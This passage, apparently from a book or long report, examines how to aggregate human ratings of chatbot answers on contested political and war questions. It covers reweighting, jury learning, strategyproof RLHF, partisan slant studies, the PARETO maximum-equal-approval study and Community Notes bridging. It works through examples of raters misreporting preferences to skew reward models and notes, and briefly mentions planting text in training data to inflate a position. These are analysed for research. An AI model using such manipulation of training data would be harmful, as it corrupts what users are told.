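Adjusting for identity means estimating how far a group's labels lean and removing that lean. This requires a baseline, and the neutral students at Stanford showed how hard one is to find. Having every group rate the same items, such as V-Dem's invented countries, corrects only for how strict each group is in general.

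Reweighting requires a target population, though not a neutral point. If the panel is weighted to match the two countries' populations, 30 million in A and 10 million in B, A's side gets 75% of the votes and answer a wins 70% of comparisons. Weighting the two countries equally produces a tie. If the target is the border town and 90% of its people side with B, answer a wins only 18%. Each target is defensible, and there is no statistical basis for choosing between them. As with the Turkish voters in Germany, reweighting also assumes that a side's raters represent the rest of that side, which is risky when they are few. If a panel has 95 raters from A's side and 5 from B's, equal weighting makes each B rater count 19 times as much as each A rater, so one frightened rater could alter the result.

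A developer could avoid the blend by training one reward model on A's side and another on B's. This would show that the two conflict, but the developer would still have to decide which one to use. Giving each user the answer their own side prefers would please most people, but few readers in A would hear about the fragments. Fleisig and colleagues instead built a system that predicts which group a hostile text targets and then how members of that group would rate it. They argue that these people are the most affected and usually know most about the harm. This is persuasive for a slur against a minority, but it doesn't settle whose ratings to use for a text about a war in which both sides are targets.

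The method in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has developers choose explicitly whose ratings count. The software learns to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men divided equally among four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and combines the results into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict.

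Eighteen moderators of online communities used jury learning to design juries for toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implied by the original dataset. This changed the verdict on 14% of comments, which shows that composition matters but not that the new verdicts were better. A jury also reflects the judgment of the person who designs it. Fleisig and colleagues point out that this person may not realise whom a text targets, or may pick jurors likely to agree with them. For example, an official in country A's information ministry could use the same software to design a jury of twelve patriots.

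Keeping the full distribution seems the most modest remedy, since the project reports that 66% of raters preferred a and 34% preferred b. Sirotkina notes that training a classifier on the spread of raters' labels requires changing only one line of code. But the 66% still depends on how many people the developer hired from each side. Gordon and colleagues object that designers also need to know who disagrees and why, which a percentage doesn't show. Even with the full distribution, the chatbot still has to write an answer when somebody asks who shelled the hospital.

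| Remedy | Result for the panel with 70% from A's side | Whose view counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | a wins 66% | Everyone hired, in the proportions hired |
| Weight by national population | a wins 70% | Every citizen equally, so mostly A's |
| Weight the sides equally | Tie | Each country equally, whatever its size |
| Predict each side separately | a for A's side, b for B's side | Each user's own side, if the developer personalises answers |
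| Jury with 3 seats for A's side and 9 for B's | b wins 70% | Whoever assigned the seats |
| Keep the full distribution | 66% for a, 34% for b | Everyone hired, until somebody has to pick an answer |

Another approach is to score answers by the support they win from both sides, which a later section covers under the name of bridging.

### Raters who exaggerate

All of these methods treat the raters' choices as sincere. The official from A's ministry has a reason to exaggerate, and exaggerating works when scores are averaged. Suppose three raters score an answer −1, 0 and +2. The mean is 0.33 and the median, the middle score, is 0. If the last rater reports +3 instead, the mean doubles to 0.67 and the median stays at 0. That rater could move the median only by reporting a score below 0, which would lower it.

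Raters who choose between two answers can't give one a score of +3, but they can exaggerate by always choosing the one their side prefers. In the pooling example, raters from A's side chose answer a nine times in ten when they rated honestly. If they chose it every time, it would win 73% of comparisons instead of 66%, and its reward lead would rise from 0.66 to 0.99. The data wouldn't show whether they were lying or had become more certain.

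A cleverer rater pretends to care about something else. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give a numerical example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fits the hospital case well. Suppose the official cares only about how much of an answer presents A's denial, and the resident only about how much presents the evidence. One answer is half denial and half evidence. The other is three quarters denial, with no evidence. The developer picks the answer with the higher combined score from the two raters.

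| | Half denial, half evidence | Three quarters denial, no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Official's honest score | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Resident's honest score | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total if both are honest** | **1.0** | **0.75** |
| Official's score when pretending to hate the evidence | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total if the official pretends** | **0.5** | **0.75** |

The official gets their preferred answer by pretending, which leaves the resident with nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one existing training method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The rater does this by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody really cares about, so no honest rater's scores offset it.

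### The price of honesty

A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the total satisfaction that the best model would give them.

The proof relies on a result about voting, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The other nine raters may hate what the one rater picks, and all ten may dislike both of the two options. This is a worst case, and raters who agree about most things would lose much less, but parties to a war are closer to it than most panels are.

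The researchers then propose a compromise that gives up less. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic plausible values. Raters can still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks as each rater compares more answers. If the number of raters also grows, the result approaches the best model for the group.

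These guarantees depend on conditions that are harder to meet in a war. The method assumes that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, and that a model can vary each feature independently. But in a short answer about the hospital, giving more room to the denial leaves less for the evidence. The guarantee also covers only a rater who acts alone. If A's ministry employs most of the panel, its employees can set the median together.

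The median also has to be close to the average, and in a divided panel it isn't. Suppose seven raters from A's side give evidence from the fragments a weight of −2, and three from B's side give it +2. The average is −0.8, which partly reflects the views of B's raters. The median is −2, the same as if B's raters had never taken part, so a rule that stops one official from exaggerating here ignores three honest people.

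Kleine Buening and colleagues mention another approach, in which the developer sets payments so that honesty is the most profitable choice, but they consider this often impractical. An official whose ministry wants the fragments forgotten is unlikely to change a mark for a bonus, and a resident who fears the soldiers at the checkpoint stands to lose more than the fee is worth.

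## American partisans rate chatbot answers

A developer that pools everyone's choices can't tell whether all the raters were indifferent to an answer or whether it pleased one side and angered the other. Two large American studies separated the two sides' ratings. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked people which party an answer favoured. Stray and colleagues asked people on each side of an issue whether they approved of an answer. Most of the raters in these studies were partisans, but they weren't directly involved in a conflict.

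### Which party does this answer favour?

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, including whether the United States should keep the death penalty. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared the answers head to head, without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 evaluations.

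The researchers measure perceived slant by having people judge whether an answer is slanted and in which direction, then averaging these judgments to score the model. In *AI's Political Architecture*, a later essay on the project, Andrew Hall argues that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer to measure against, and that users' perceptions determine whether they will trust a model.

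An average near zero can mean that nobody saw a slant, or that each party saw the answer as biased against itself, as the hostile media effect predicts. To tell these apart, the researchers also needed each party's average.

Republicans and Democrats mostly saw a slant in the same direction. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, both groups thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker left-leaning slant in the models of seven. People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's. They rated models from xAI, which advertises unbiased answers, as the second most slanted.

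In the Beirut study, the two groups' average ratings fell on opposite sides of "fair". Here, the Democratic and Republican averages fell on the same side, and Democrats had no partisan reason to say that chatbots favoured them. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the answers leaned left by American standards. It doesn't show that Democrats thought the answers were unfair, because a Democrat can consider an answer both Democratic and correct. Like the crowd workers who rated news articles for Budak and colleagues, these raters could describe an answer's direction without accusing anyone of bias.

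DeepSeek's models, like Google's, were statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average. American officials had found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Both results can be true because perceived slant measures only the dispute raters are asked about, so a model can be neutral between Democrats and Republicans and still favour Beijing.

The rankings also go out of date quickly. When the researchers repeated the test on models released by late summer 2025, xAI's Grok scored as the most left-leaning, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models that Hall's essay compares.

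### Telling a model to be neutral

The researchers then gave the models a short instruction to be neutral. People saw less left-leaning slant in the new answers, and the change was largest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. One Google model's new answer about the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides and mentioned that the states remain divided. Without the instruction, an Alibaba model's answer had supported abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

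The instruction changed the answers' vocabulary as well as their content. According to Harrison, neutral answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful" more often. Raters may have responded partly to these words, which a model can add without representing either side any better. In the invented hospital case, a chatbot could call the shelling "a complex situation that calls for careful consideration" and leave out the shell fragments.

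Hall calls neutrality "not a panacea" and says that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh perceptions of slant. His essay cites a February 2024 exchange in which a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed that answer, but the episode shows why a developer can't apply the same instruction to every question.

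### Maximum equal approval, formally

An answer, such as a refusal, can favour neither party and still be useless. Stray and colleagues therefore look for an answer that both sides actively approve of. Their definition uses two scores for every possible answer y to a question, s₁(y) for approval from one side and s₂(y) for approval from the other.

They first rule out answers that another answer could improve on at nobody's expense. An answer y is on the Pareto frontier if there is no other answer z that one side likes more and the other side likes at least as much:

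no z exists with s₁(z) ≥ s₁(y) and s₂(z) ≥ s₂(y), where at least one of the two is strictly greater

Among the answers that remain, they choose the one with the smallest gap between the sides:

maximum equal approval = the answer on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls. If the frontier is continuous and each side likes some answer more than the other side does, the two approval scores are therefore equal at exactly one point. In practice, researchers can test only a few answers, so they pick the one whose scores are closest to equal.

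The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans are divided mainly by values, such as gun control and carbon taxes. For each issue, they took ten real questions or comments from Reddit, ranging from neutral to heavily charged, and lightly edited them into questions for a chatbot. Each question got eight answers, making 1,600 in total. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side and a conclusion that took no position.

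The 7,434 participants each read four answers, each on a different issue, and rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers released the resulting 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO. Participants also stated their own position on each issue, and the researchers used it to assign them to a side on that issue. They did not use party labels, which made sense because most participants took the conservative position on some issues and the liberal position on others.

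The table gives average approval across all 20 issues. The scale runs from 0 (strongly disagree) through 0.5 (neither agree nor disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so a score of 0.60 means mild approval, not that 60% of people approved.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
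| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

These averages can illustrate the definition if they are treated as scores for eight answers to a single question. Grok's default has a gap of 0.01, the same as the balanced answer's, but both sides rate the balanced answer higher, so Grok's is not on the frontier. Gemini's and Llama's defaults are not on it either, because Claude's does at least as well with both sides and better with one. Of the five remaining answers, the balanced one has the smallest gap, so it is the maximum equal approval answer. The gap is 0.06 for Claude's default and 0.12 for GPT's.

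GPT's default stays on the frontier because liberals prefer it to the balanced answer. Moving to the balanced answer raises conservatives' approval by 0.08 and lowers liberals' by 0.03. A developer that averaged approval over all its raters would also choose the balanced answer over the default, unless more than about 73% of the raters were liberals. Maximum equal approval doesn't depend on the share of raters who are liberals, which is its main advantage over the pooled reward models described in the previous section.

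The balanced answer came out best on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than three. The result for any one issue is less certain, because only about 90 people on each side rated each kind of answer to its questions. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the two sides' averages has a margin of error of about 0.09, so on some issues the top answer probably came out best by chance. GPT wrote all the balanced answers, so it also isn't clear how those from other models would have done.

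### Do partisans want balanced answers?

People approved of the balanced answers almost as much as answers written entirely from their own side, with approval less than 10% lower on average. Stray and colleagues take this as a sign that partisans would keep using a balanced model. On some issues the drop was much larger, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving money from the police to social services.

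The researchers attribute these large losses to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. They say the balanced answers were unbiased because each side always had its own paragraph. But two paragraphs of equal length can differ in strength, and conservatives may have disliked the balanced abortion answers partly because GPT argued poorly against abortion. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have asked opponents of abortion to write the paragraph against it.

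Hall's essay reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers scored as unslanted much higher in quality than slanted ones. This seems to contradict Stray and colleagues, whose participants most approved of one-sided answers they agreed with. The likely explanation is that people often don't notice a slant in their own direction. Hall's essay grouped answers by how slanted people found them, while Stray and colleagues knew which answers were one-sided because they had requested them that way. Their participants rated one-sided answers from their own side as slightly fairer than balanced ones, though the difference was at most 2% on average.

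Fairness ratings from only one side therefore can't show whether an answer is balanced or flatters that side. For example, a developer that hired only emigrants from country B as raters could get very high fairness ratings for an answer written by B's government.

### Who gets to be a side?

Stray and colleagues chose the issues themselves and reduced each to a question with two positions, usually taken from earlier opinion surveys. On abortion, the choice was between "legal in all/most cases" and "illegal in all/most cases". Someone who would ban abortion after 15 weeks might struggle to choose, and the second option grouped people who would ban it from conception with people who would allow several exceptions.

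In the hospital case, the choice of question could change who is on each side. On "Who fired the shell?", people mostly divide by country. On "Should the army give up the town?", some of A's citizens may join B's side because they are tired of the war. An answer that gets equal approval from both sides may no longer do so if the sides are drawn by the other question.

For future work, the researchers suggest finding the sides by clustering people's opinions. This would guarantee representation to any like-minded group of at least n/k people, where n is the population and k is the number of positions. Representation would depend on a group's size, regardless of how plausible its ideas are. In the hospital case, A has 30 million people and B has 10 million. With two positions, a group needs 20 million people to be sure of a place, so B could be left out of an answer about its own war. With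 four positions, the threshold is 10 million, and B just qualifies. Somebody must still choose k and decide whether the relevant population is the town, the two countries or the world. Nobody has tested this method on chatbot answers.

Once a group counts as a side, it gets the same weight as the others, however small it is, so its influence jumps at the threshold. A position held by 4% of people might have no influence on an answer, while one held by 6% might have as much as the other 94%. Stray (2025), one of the researchers, notes in an earlier essay, *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, that an adversary could exploit this by making a position look more popular than it is, for example by planting text in a model's training data. A's ministry could use the same method to invent a third side that blames the hospital's own doctors.

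Another objection is that equal weight is unjust when one side is much more powerful. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities are often the weaker side, so equal weight usually helps the weak. But this reply fails when a minority rules, as white people did in South Africa under apartheid. Equal weight would have given that small minority as much say as everyone else combined. Stray and colleagues also argue that openly favouring one side would drive the other away and leave people with no shared source of information. They accept that one side's approval may sometimes deserve more weight, but they don't say how to recognise those cases.

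### A side can gain by withholding approval

Stray and colleagues don't consider what happens if raters on one side deliberately report less approval than they feel. Their participants had little reason to do this, but raters in a war would have a strong reason if they expected their ratings to train a widely used chatbot.

In this invented example, the project has three answers about the hospital. A's raters then agree among themselves to lower every score by 0.30.

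| Answer | A's honest score | B's score | Honest gap | A's lowered score | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the fragments and A's denial | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Each government blames the other | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0** | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stresses A's denial and barely mentions the fragments | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | **0.05** |

All three answers are on the frontier before and after the change. The middle answer wins with honest scores, but the last answer, which A's raters like best, wins with A's lowered scores. The researchers also suggest measuring balance by the ratio of the two scores or by the lower score, but the winner would be the same.

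The rule also moves towards A's side if A's raters distrust all chatbots and sincerely score every answer 0.30 lower. In the extreme case, where one side likes every answer on the frontier less than the other side does, the rule picks the answer the unhappy side likes most. B's raters could make the middle answer win again by lowering their own scores by 0.30, but the project would then record only 0.30 approval from each side for an answer that both had honestly scored at 0.60.

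A developer could make this harder by comparing each side's score for an answer with the highest score that side gives to any answer. Lowering every score equally would then no longer help. A's raters could still cheat by giving 0 to everything except their favourite, but that would be easier to spot. The proof about strategyproof methods in the previous section implies that no fix can completely remove the incentive to cheat without a serious drawback.

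### When one side is wrong about the facts

Approval doesn't measure truth, and Stray and colleagues don't claim that it does; they left factual disputes to later work. But they argue that facts and values are hard to separate, and suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust. This describes many of A's citizens, who might accept that the fragments exist but not trust the investigators who examined them, even though there is a fact about which army fired the shell.

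The researchers hypothesize that their rule would encourage accuracy because each side would object to the other's misleading claims, which would push the winning answer away from those claims. They call this an empirical question and haven't tested it.

The rule works only if people object more strongly to false claims than to true ones they dislike. B's raters would object to an answer that left out the fragments, while many of A's raters would object just as sincerely to one that included them. The rule can't distinguish the correct objection from the mistaken one, and in the table above the honest winner leaves the fragments out. It also can't catch a falsehood that both sides believe, since nobody would object to it.

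Participants' comments in the PARETO study give the hypothesis little support. Among people who liked a balanced answer, 88% praised its respectful tone and 66% its even-handedness, according to a model that classified the comments. Only 13% mentioned accuracy and 3% evidence. The comments aren't strong evidence against the hypothesis either, because a 150-word answer about values contains few facts to praise.

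Stray's essay accidentally illustrates the problem. Stray asked a small version of Llama whether the war in Gaza was a genocide and got three answers. One leaned towards no and one towards yes. Stray expected the third to come closest to maximum equal approval because it gave arguments for both. But its conclusion described genocide as "not a standard or universally accepted term in international law", which is wrong. The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines the crime, and most states have joined it. The dispute is over whether this war fits the definition. Stray didn't survey anyone about the answers, so nobody knows whether either side would have objected to the error.

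A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could take disputed questions whose answers are on record, ask both sides whether they approve of various accurate and inaccurate answers, and check how often the winning answer is accurate. They could start by checking the factual claims in the 1,600 answers in PARETO, which is public.

Few participants complained of false balance, which means giving two sides equal credit when the evidence or the moral case is lopsided. People strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they read, and 10% of their comments on those answers complained of false balance, or roughly 15 comments across about 3,700 readings. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Far more of the comments, 45%, called the answer one-sided, even though every answer had a paragraph for each side. False balance is probably a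 bigger problem for questions of fact, which the study avoided.

The researchers also answer the worry that a model could spread terrible ideas by repeating them. They argue that if enough people believe an idea to make it controversial, suppressing it is probably a mistake, because people excluded from democratic debate may turn against democracy. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to imminent violence. In a war, that exception could cover much of what each side says about the other, and somebody would have to decide when it applied.

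### The Washington Post's test and its critic

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* published a test of six chatbots, which Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) also covered. The *Post* classified each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both, a scoring rule that rewards balance regardless of the facts. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

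One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the American economy. This counted as balance under the *Post*'s rule, even though the argument was speculative and international law prohibits such conquest. A model that explained the law and gave no argument for conquest would have counted as left-leaning. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so demanding a conservative answer would mean treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion.

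A critic who repeated the test for GPT-5.5 and Claude made a similar objection. The critic argued that most Republicans don't want to conquer territory for its resources or live under an authoritarian government, so a model that rejects these ideas isn't siding with Democrats. The critic also argued that there is ample evidence that tariffs do harm, and that many Republicans used to cite it, so a model that reports it appears left-leaning only because the Republican Party has changed its position.

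The critic also objected to the *Post*'s instructions, which limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. The replication removed these restrictions in stages and used AI models to classify the answers.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s instructions, repeated by the critic | about 80% | 38% |
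| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No special instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Most of the lean that the *Post* reported for GPT-5.5 therefore depended on how the *Post* asked its questions and what they were about. A 30-word limit leaves little room for a second argument. PARETO's default answers were limited to 150 words, so they may also be less balanced than the answers people normally see.

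Under a stricter rule that counted any preference for the left, the critic's AI judges found a lean in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions, though it was usually mild. Only 21% of the answers failed to give right-leaning arguments serious consideration. The share of GPT-5.5's answers counted as biased can therefore be 16% or 73%, depending on whether "biased" means leaving out one side or preferring the other.

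To remove fringe questions, the critic kept only those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This is a reasonable way to identify a live dispute, but like the clustering rule, it depends on how many people hold a view, not on the evidence for it. If support for conquest among Republicans rose from 20% to 40%, the question would return to the test, and a model that ignored the case for conquest would then count as biased even though its answers hadn't changed. A false claim would also qualify as a side of the debate if enough people believed it. In the hospital case, the claim that B fired the shell would easily meet the 30% threshold, because four fifths of A's citizens blame B.

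For factual questions, a developer should score accuracy separately and check it before approval. It would exclude inaccurate answers, however popular, and could use maximum equal approval to choose among the rest. In the hospital case, every eligible answer would have to mention the fragments, and raters from both sides would judge how the answer described the denial, the uncertainty and the victims. Because the developer would be deciding which evidence is sound, it should publish that decision and its reasons.

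### What these results can't tell a developer about a war

Both studies used only American participants, and most of the issues were policies that Americans could vote on. Some participants surely had a personal stake in issues such as deportation or student debt. But they could say what they thought without risking arrest, and the consent form for the PARETO study warned only that they might find some political content uncomfortable.

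The two sides were also easy to recruit in similar numbers. Stray and colleagues aimed for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates, and when conservatives were slow to sign up, they raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00. Such a small raise wouldn't fix a shortage of raters in a besieged town. If only ten people from one side take part and ratings again have a standard deviation of 0.3, that side's average has a margin of error of about 0.19. That is larger than the gap of 0.12 for GPT's default answers, so the rule could by chance pick an answer with a gap that size over a balanced one.

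Approval would probably also be lower. On all 20 American issues, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. For the question about genocide in Gaza, Stray suggests the best equal result might be only 20% approval from each side. Maximum equal approval is meant to keep the trust of both sides, and an answer that four fifths of each side reject can't do that.

The most serious difference is that raters may be too afraid to give their real scores. Suppose that B's raters live in the border town controlled by A's army and are afraid to criticise A. Their honest score for the answer that stresses A's denial is 0.40, but they report 0.80. A's raters honestly give it 0.75. No other answer in the table now scores higher with either side, so this answer is the only one on the frontier and wins automatically. The project would record high and nearly equal approval from both sides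 for the answer that B's raters like least.

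## Scoring by agreement across opposing sides

To use maximum equal approval, a developer must know which side each rater is on, and asking this can be dangerous in a war. Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social media platform X, infers raters' sides from their ratings. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Researchers call this kind of scoring "bridging".

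X's Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. At first it counted votes and showed a note once 84% of its ratings were favourable, so a large enough faction could get any note published. On 28 February 2022 Twitter switched to a model that infers which side each rater is on from the raters' past disagreements.

### How a note earns its score

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model, which predicts each rating from four terms:

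predicted rating = general mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Leniency is how readily a rater marks notes helpful in general. Viewpoint scores can be positive or negative, so multiplying the rater's by the note's raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The software searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without being told anyone's politics, and people who consistently rate notes alike end up with similar viewpoint scores.

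Only the note's helpfulness counts towards publication. In the original version, X showed a note if it scored at least 0.40 and marked it as unhelpful if it scored −0.08 or less. Anything in between needed more ratings. X has since added further checks around this model.

Suppose 90 supporters of country A and 10 supporters of country B rate two notes about the war. A's supporters have a viewpoint of 1 and B's have −1. The general mean is 0.2, and nobody is unusually lenient or strict.

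| | Note loved by A's side | Note mildly liked by both |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from A's supporters | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average rating from B's supporters | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Note's helpfulness** | **0.3** | **0.5** |
| Shown to the public? | No | Yes |

For the first note, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for A's supporters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for B's, which matches their ratings. The old rule would have shown the first note and hidden the other.

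If only A's supporters had rated the first note, the model could attribute their enthusiasm either to the note's helpfulness or to a shared viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues made the model's penalty for large helpfulness scores five times as heavy as its penalty for large viewpoint scores. The model would therefore attribute most of the enthusiasm to viewpoint and give the note a helpfulness score of only about 0.13.

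The formula doesn't include whether a note is true. If a note reports that the shell fragments came from A's artillery, and the two sides' ratings are the reverse of those for the first note, its helpfulness is again 0.3 and it stays hidden.

In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. Republicans in particular found the model's choices more helpful. The researchers, who all worked at Twitter, found a smaller effect of 26% in their next survey.

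The change may also have affected how people rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after it. A score for how cleanly contributors split into two camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, though the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. The same pattern appeared among people who contributed in both periods, but other changes on the platform could have caused it. Ten outside evaluators scored 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant.

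Contributors have a reason to guess what others will think, because they must earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the notes' eventual status. FIGNEWS similarly gave a prize for labels close to those of other teams.

### Most notes never appear

In the system's first four years, volunteers wrote about 1.6 million notes. In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) found that 8.3% of these notes had been shown publicly and 87.7% still needed more ratings. Of the posts with at least one proposed note, 13.55% had a note shown publicly. Volunteers proposed 90 notes for Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot, and X had shown none of them.

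Later data show how much the share depends on the subject. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings each and sorted some of them by keyword.

| Subject | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| All notes | 10.85% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

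Notes on Ukraine did better than average, while notes on Gaza did worse than notes on any other subject the researchers tracked, so war alone doesn't explain a low share. Ukraine notes divided raters less along the main line of disagreement, possibly because few raters on X take Russia's side. If so, agreement between the platform's camps would be weak evidence of agreement between the countries at war.

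Many proposed notes are wrong or unnecessary, so a low share isn't necessarily a fault. But Mohammadi and colleagues report that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined accurate notes on the 2024 US election and found that X never showed 74% of them. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) mentions researchers who suspect that bridging can't moderate the most polarised posts, perhaps by design.

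Notes also arrive late, after an average of 26 hours in the four-year data, while a post on X typically gets half of its reposts within about six. X began piloting a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism of the delays, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on political posts were more likely to do so.

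The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research that found contributors' verdicts often matched those of professional fact-checkers. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites other research that found crowds less accurate than professionals. Contributors also depend on professionals, since about one note in twenty cites a fact-checking source. Raters would have less to check a note against in a war that fact-checkers can't reach.

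### The model may find the wrong disagreement

The model represents each rater's viewpoint as a single number, which it learns from whatever divides the platform's raters most. On X, this division resembles left against right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with two viewpoint numbers and found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Notes on immigration varied almost entirely along the first division, while notes on Israel and Gaza varied about as much along the second as along the first.

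Some notes get agreement across one division but split raters on the other. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also barely divided them on the second measure, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most on it. Adding the second number to the model wouldn't be enough to get these divisive notes published, because their helpfulness scores were low in both versions of the model. A designer would have to choose between requiring agreement across both divisions, which would mean publishing fewer notes, and requiring it across either one, which would mean publishing more.

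A war between two small countries, A and B, might not show up in either measure. Suppose most raters are Americans, and A has supporters among both liberals and conservatives. Both groups could approve of a note repeating A's denial, and the model would count this as bridging even if nobody from B agreed.

The Oversight Board describes a worse possibility, in which two large groups that disagree about most things share a prejudice against a third. The system could then mistake their shared prejudice for common ground and publish a note hostile to the third group. Organisations from South Asia gave the Board some evidence of majorities dominating notes in India, though the Board considers it too limited to generalise from. Meta built its own notes system on X's published code, and the Board advised against introducing it in countries in crisis or protracted conflict.

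Learning viewpoints locally might help. X already runs extra models for groups defined by region, country or language, but each still represents viewpoint with a single number. None of the 149 published notes in Greek script got its status from one of these models.

### Three impostors are enough

Bridging also requires raters on both sides. Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of the Greek notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, that share rose to 11.7%, about the same as for notes in general. The low rate was mostly due to a shortage of raters, which is harder to fix during a war.

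A shortage of raters on one side also makes cheating easy. In the earlier example, A's ministry could open accounts that spend months rating ordinary notes the way B's supporters do, so that the model would give them a viewpoint of −1. If three of these accounts then rate the note loved by A's side as helpful, the average rating from apparent supporters of B rises from 0 to 3/13, or 0.23. The note's helpfulness rises from 0.30 to about 0.42, and X shows it. If B had 90 real raters, the ministry would need 23 such accounts to get the note shown.

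Blocking a note is also easy. If five more of B's supporters mark the mildly liked note "not helpful", its helpfulness falls from 0.50 to 0.38 and it disappears. Those raters might sincerely dislike the note, or they might be misreporting their views to block it.

These calculations leave out the system's filters, which catch some abuse. The original version excluded raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than 66% of the time. Together with its other checks, this removed about half of all raters. An impostor can still pass by rating scam notes sensibly, and an honest rater from a small side may fail because they often disagree with the majority.

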